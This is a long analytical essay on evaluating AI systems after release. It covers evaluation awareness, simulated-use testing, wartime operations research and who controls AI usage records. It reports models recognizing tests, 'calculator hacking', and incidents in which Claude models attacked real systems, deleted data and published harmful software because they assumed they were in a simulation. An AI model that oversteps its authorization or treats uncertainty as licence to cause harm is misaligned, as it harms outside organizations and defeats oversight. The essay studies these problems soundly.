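The first column shows that GPT-5.2 could recognize nearly every conventional test when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style wording, but a model may not do this unprompted while working on a task. The other columns are better evidence that awareness of being tested could affect behavior, although they miss any reasoning that the model does not write down.

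Some evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested changes results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced tests of models' conduct. This awareness can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on research with OpenAI, reports that it rose from 2 to 20.6 percent between an early and a late version of one model. A developer that ran the same test on both versions might see better behavior and be unable to tell whether the model had improved or had become better at spotting the test.

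### Tests built from real conversations

The second row of the table comes from OpenAI's simulations, in which a model writes the next reply in users' past conversations. Simulated use looked almost the same as real use on the first measure and differed by at most a factor of 2.6 on the others. This similarity is much of the method's appeal, because a model that cannot distinguish simulated use from real use should behave the same way in both.

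Williams and colleagues also checked whether their forecasts predicted the direction of change for kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had previously caused trouble, were right in seven of the 13, about the same as chance. Those prompts also came from real use, but OpenAI had selected them for difficulty, so they were not typical of real use.

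Across 60 comparisons from three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Even a forecast of no change would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. In the test that the researchers had specified in advance, the simulation did not beat the no-change forecast overall.

To find the source of the errors, they had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. The requests and the model were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated product and its tools. That difference mattered more than changes in what people asked, and it caused most of the worst errors, including the forecast for "calculator hacking" that was too low by a factor of 21. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor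 of about 2.5.

Copying the product is hardest for agents, which may edit files or contact other programs hundreds of times in one task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

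The method still depends on past requests. If a new model can do something that its predecessor could not, people will ask for things that no old conversation contains.

### When the simulation was real

In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which testing caused harm. Claude models were taking part in security exercises against fictional targets. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because an outside company had set up the exercises incorrectly. The models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. One model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Another copied a company's user data and deleted some of its records.

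Mythos 5, the model that published the software, repeatedly and mistakenly wrote that it was in a simulation, and treated this as permission to do harm. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well because it suspects a test. Anthropic suggests that its models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because much of their training takes place in simulated settings.

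Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It later decided this explanation had relied too much on what the models wrote. When it showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the record, they were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue.

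Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no legitimate solution. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The lower rate is not clear evidence of improvement, because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the setting was simulated, which this time was true. Nobody knows how they would act in a real setting, and Anthropic describes building tests that represent behavior in use as an open problem.

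### What laboratories can do

The best argument for laboratory tests is that they can find a danger before it reaches anyone. Drug companies test compounds before giving them to patients, and engineers simulate an aircraft before anyone flies it. OpenAI found calculator hacking by running an automated search on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, and would have found it before release if it had run the search then. But this is only one success, with a fairly common behavior, and tests still miss what nobody thought to look for. For example, OpenAI did not measure flattery before a ChatGPT update. Tests can also cause harm. Besides the four incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case at the UK AI Security Institute, where a Claude model took unauthorized actions online after testers had deliberately connected it to the internet.

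Researchers in a laboratory can also change one thing at a time. Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering. Its score for getting a whole family right fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent in mathematics and similar tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent in vision. This difference could be hard to see in logs of use, because people tend to choose more reasoning for harder questions. Anthropic likewise replayed the incidents with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. It was much less likely to continue when given clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The two models therefore need different remedies, which the original records alone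 would not have shown.

An experiment of this kind cannot show how often the situation arises. The overall risk is the product of two numbers:

harm per use = frequency of the dangerous situation × chance of harm in that situation

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found harmful access in six, or roughly one in 23,500. The 80 percent in the replica is consistent with that rate, since few of those runs would have combined an open connection with an exercise that pushed the model toward real targets. Laboratory tests are good at measuring how often a model causes harm under such conditions, but usually only records of use can show how often the conditions arise.

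It is not acceptable to wait for records of very rare or very grave harms before estimating how likely a model is to cause them. A test that creates the dangerous situation on purpose can also supply the kind of outside knowledge that Wald needed about the missing bombers. But no results from use exist to check such a test against, so the most important forecasts are also the least tested. Developers can check their methods on milder misbehavior, as OpenAI did, but success there is only modest evidence that the methods work for catastrophes.

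Field data may also describe a model that has already been withdrawn. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026 and published results in November. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 came out between those dates. By November, Google had also withdrawn Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was new when they used it to help select the questions. A study that needed a year of records could not have kept up with these changes. More than three years passed between the release of Epic's second sepsis model and the four-site study.

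This objection is weaker than it appears, partly because laboratory results also go out of date. METR's comparison covered models that were already being replaced. Some models also stay in use for years. More than 100 health care organizations still had Epic's first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. A new model may also behave much like the last one. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehavior varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, perhaps because the company kept changing the product around it. A laboratory test of a fixed model would miss those changes.

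Records of what people ask for also remain useful after the model that answered those requests is replaced, so OpenAI could use old conversations to test new models. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using results from the field to correct laboratory tests. If monitoring showed that AI-written code worked but that programmers often misunderstood and misapplied it, the model's developer could add a test of how easy the code is to read, and run it on the next model before anyone used that model's code.

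## Who holds the records and who can act on them

Measuring an AI system in use achieves little unless the result reaches someone who can change the system. Wartime analysts worked beside commanders who could order a change in tactics. With AI, one company may hold the conversation logs, another may see what happened afterward, and a regulator may see neither.

### The analyst's place in a wartime command

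Morse and Kimball thought an operations research group needed broad knowledge but very little power. They had noticed that analysts who moved into executive posts lost much of their usefulness as analysts. An analyst had to keep questioning assumptions that a commander eventually had to accept in order to decide. This combination of knowledge and little power was unusual in the military, where officers normally knew more as their authority grew. Security officers took a great deal of persuading before they released highly secret information to people who would only study it.

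The group also needed direct contact with the person who made the decision. The study of convoy size went to the authority that controlled convoys, and Morse and Kimball believed that a similar report sent anywhere else would have had no effect. According to the Air Ministry history, Fighter Command's section moved away from the operations and intelligence staff for a short period in 1943, and its work soon fell below standard. At a meeting that none of its analysts attended, Coastal Command decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace its depth charge. The history calls this "almost certainly a mistake".

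Analysts needed some freedom to choose their problems, because busy officers could not be expected to know which questions might be answered with numbers. The staff who kept most of region A's aircraft near the coast, for example, did not know they had a problem. H. Larnder, who had led the first section at Fighter Command, wrote in a 1943 memorandum for Coastal Command's analysts that they could report on a subject simply because they felt they should. But the commander-in-chief decided the overall scope of their work.

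### What the analysts could not say

Larnder's memorandum compared the analyst to a "court jester", who could say things that nobody else could. The analyst could speak this freely only inside the command. Reports for outsiders normally needed the air staff's approval and a covering letter. Larnder gave the example of a study that finds the best way to use some equipment and also finds that the command has consistently used it badly. He said the analysts' section should rewrite the report so that other commands would learn the first finding but could not work out the second. Anyone who judged the command by its circulated reports would therefore have thought it more competent than it was.

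Even inside a command, some findings had little effect. In *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006), Dyson recalls evaluating Monica for Bomber Command's operational research section. Monica was a radar in a bomber's tail that squealed when another aircraft came up behind. Halifax bombers were more likely than Lancasters to have it, and the two types differed in their loss rates and in the danger of their missions, so Dyson compared aircraft with and without Monica within each raid and type, then added up the differences. Monica had no detectable effect on losses. Most crews were already switching it off because of false alarms, so no commander needed to act on the finding.

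Dyson and his superior, Reuben Smeed, concluded that gunners rarely saw the fighters that shot them down. Without two of its gun turrets, a bomber would have flown 50 miles per hour faster, with a crew of five instead of seven. According to Dyson, B. G. Dickins, who headed the section, never seriously pressed Arthur Harris, the commander-in-chief, to remove the turrets.

With two fewer men in each bomber, aircraft losses could have risen by up to 40 percent without more men being lost. That makes the proposal look worth a trial, but nobody knows how German pilots would have responded to bombers with fewer guns. Dyson was also writing six decades later. The Air Ministry history gives a more favorable account, in which Harris drew heavily on the scientists' advice. Both accounts could be right if the section influenced navigation and equipment but not beliefs the command considered settled.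 In a recorded interview, *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, Dyson says nobody ever told the command its basic strategy was wrong.

### Where the method worked, and where it overreached

Analysts needed many similar operations, results they could see quickly, and an agreed aim. Convoys met all three conditions, but Bomber Command's campaign against Berlin did not. According to Dyson, Bomber Command made 16 heavy attacks between November 1943 and March 1944 and lost 492 bombers. Cloud hid the city for weeks at a time, so photographs could not show how badly the bombing was going. Harris hoped the campaign would knock Germany out of the war, and counting bombs on target could not measure progress toward that.

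*Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) gives another reason for the wartime successes. Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar was forty years old, and a naval officer could then spend a career learning to use such ships. In the Second World War, much of the equipment was so new that nobody had long experience with it, so an outsider with numbers could compete with an expert's judgment. This argument fits AI well because few people have used any current model for more than a few months.

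After the war, analysts at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere extended these methods to decisions about the distant future, such as which forces a country should build, and called this work systems analysis. *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* says the work was harder because looking further ahead added variables, compounded the uncertainties and gave the enemy more time to react. It calls the techniques for handling these difficulties "less than satisfactory". Acquisition Talk's *Difference between operations research and systems analysis* (2020) goes further, arguing that operations research starts with known criteria and alternatives while systems analysis has "no givens". This makes the wartime work sound easier than it was, since choosing the right measure was often the hardest part, but wartime analysts could usually try a measure and soon see whether it helped.

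Kahn and Mann thought that some of their colleagues in the field had "claimed entirely too much". In their textbook example, reproduced in Isegoria's *It is to be feared that it may have become too popular* (2017), an attacker divides a budget between aircraft and bombs to attack two defended airfields. An attacker with little money should buy mostly aircraft and concentrate on one airfield, while a rich one can afford more bombs and attack both. Anyone could work that out without the analysis, which adds numbers. But in many real cases, analysts had to simplify the problem so much that the result was worth less than an intuitive judgment about the original one.

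Critics also objected to the analysts' distance from the people they advised. Solly Zuckerman, a wartime adviser on bombing, charged that RAND's researchers studied nuclear forces far from military and other policymakers. Blackett had said much the same about 25 years earlier. A RAND researcher, replying in The New York Review of Books, called these charges "absurdities". Whoever was right, no one could test a plan for nuclear war by trying it repeatedly.

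The same distinction is useful for AI, although these writers were not discussing it. A company can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong refund advice, change the chatbot's instructions and measure again within a week. Whether AI will make a country's workforce better off in ten years is harder to measure, because there will be only one outcome to observe, people disagree about the aim, and feedback is very slow. Usage records can inform an answer, but an analyst who presents a precise one would repeat the mistake that Kahn and Mann described.

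### Where the records of AI use are

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts information about AI in use by who is likely to have it. The first two columns of this table are based on the paper, and the third adds what each party could change.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
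| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model | The model |
| Host, which runs the model on its servers | How much each customer uses the model, and the text that passes through | Who may use the model |
| Application provider | Its own users' activity and complaints | The instructions, the tools and the choice of model |
| Organization using the application | What happened to its patients, customers or code | Which tasks people give to AI |
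| People affected | What happened to them | Usually very little |

One company may have several of these roles. OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it can see far more of how people use ChatGPT than of how they use Duolingo Max, a language-learning product that another company built on one of OpenAI's models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, people can run the model on their own machines, and nobody can collect complete records of its use.

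Morse and Kimball expected operations research to fail in home heating because the industry was so fragmented that data would be hard to gather and nobody could act on the results. AI is less fragmented, since a few companies supply the leading models, but a hospital that notices a pattern of bad advice from a model may be unable to see or change the model's instructions.

Even companies that want to share records face obstacles. Rao and colleagues report that a company's privacy promises to business customers can prevent it from passing on information. Employers may not know which AI systems their staff use on personal accounts. Participants in the NIST workshops were also unsure where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Competition and administrative work also discourage companies from sharing.

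Skilled investigators can also fail when their access is limited. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. One team's failure is weak evidence about how much access is enough, but it shows why being allowed to chat with a model is not the same as being able to audit it.

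### Proposals for wider access

Stein and colleagues want governments to begin by asking for a few numbers. These include how many people use a system, how much they use it in each industry and region, what they use it for, and how often it has access to tools such as a web browser. These numbers would provide some of the exposure data that incident databases lack.

Governments could ask companies to volunteer this information, which is quick and flexible but risks selection bias, or they could require it. Stein and colleagues suggest modelling a requirement on a 2017 British law that lets the Office for National Statistics compel businesses to answer its surveys. This would work only if officials knew enough to ask for the right data, so the researchers recommend starting small and revising the requests.

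*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, adds that regulators should make companies give access to external assessors and vetted researchers. It also recommends that each company make a senior employee responsible for monitoring after release. Stein and Dunlop see a serious danger in broader access, because a government that scanned people's conversations with chatbots could restrict political freedom. They mention the option of limiting usage monitoring to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

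These proposals rest mainly on comparisons with other industries, which give mixed support. Investigating transport accidents sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, and medical incident reporting worked best when hospitals had standard ways to correct the problem. Someone must therefore be required to respond to the data collected. The agreement among these publications also counts for less because Merlin Stein co-wrote two of them and reviewed a draft of the NIST report.

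### What the law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to monitor how those systems perform after sale. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Providers will need to check which date now applies to their system.

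American state laws concentrate on the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

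Illinois's SB 315 goes further on independence. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Incident reports under these laws will count only severe events, so regulators would still need exposure data and samples of ordinary use.

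### Inside or outside

Someone who works inside a company can follow the whole wartime cycle. They can see a strange pattern in the logs, ask the engineers what changed, try a correction and measure again. Outsiders usually cannot, and by the time they publish, the company may have replaced the model. Morse and Kimball warned that research became "an empty exercise" without an administrator who could act on it.

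Outsiders can sometimes work out an unpublished figure. Morse and Kimball describe a store that wanted to know its share of a city's retail sales when newspapers published only changes from earlier periods, as ratios. An analyst worked out the city's total by combining these ratios with the published corrections of a few known errors. But the store still didn't know why people shopped elsewhere, and an outsider who estimates a chatbot's traffic similarly wouldn't know why it fails.

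The argument for independent analysts is that an employer can suppress the findings that outsiders most need. Bomber Command's analysts could improve a raid much more easily than they could question the bombing strategy. An AI company's analysts may likewise be free to report that a feature annoys users but not that a profitable product makes users worse off. Even if the analysts are honest, readers who see only what the company chose to release cannot tell what it left out.

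Paying an outsider does not solve this by itself. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. The arrangements AI companies have tried so far are compromises. Anthropic let outside groups choose questions about Claude's users but ran the analyses itself. It also redacted much of METR's evidence on how fast AI was improving.

Part of the problem is that the company with the best records is often the one that built the model. Vannevar Bush, who ran American weapons research during the war, wanted to keep developers apart from those who analyzed equipment in use. Surfing Complexity quotes his view that the "two points of view do not, I believe, often mix to advantage". Bush mainly wanted to protect his laboratories from military interference, but Morse and Kimball wanted a similar separation for the analyst's sake. They thought an analyst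 should belong to the organization that used the equipment and be somewhat suspicious of the laboratory that made it.

By that standard, the closest equivalent of a wartime section is a team at a hospital or bank that uses AI and has a contractual right to the logs the team needs. The team would see the outcomes and could change how staff used the system, as Penda did when it coached its clinicians. Developers still need their own analysts, because only the developer can retrain the model. Those analysts should report to someone other than the managers who built or sell it.

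Neither team should have the final word on claims that a product is safe for the public. An outside auditor needs a legal right to check those claims against a random sample of records and to publish the results without the company's approval. The company could still remove personal details and security secrets, provided the auditor could see what it had removed.
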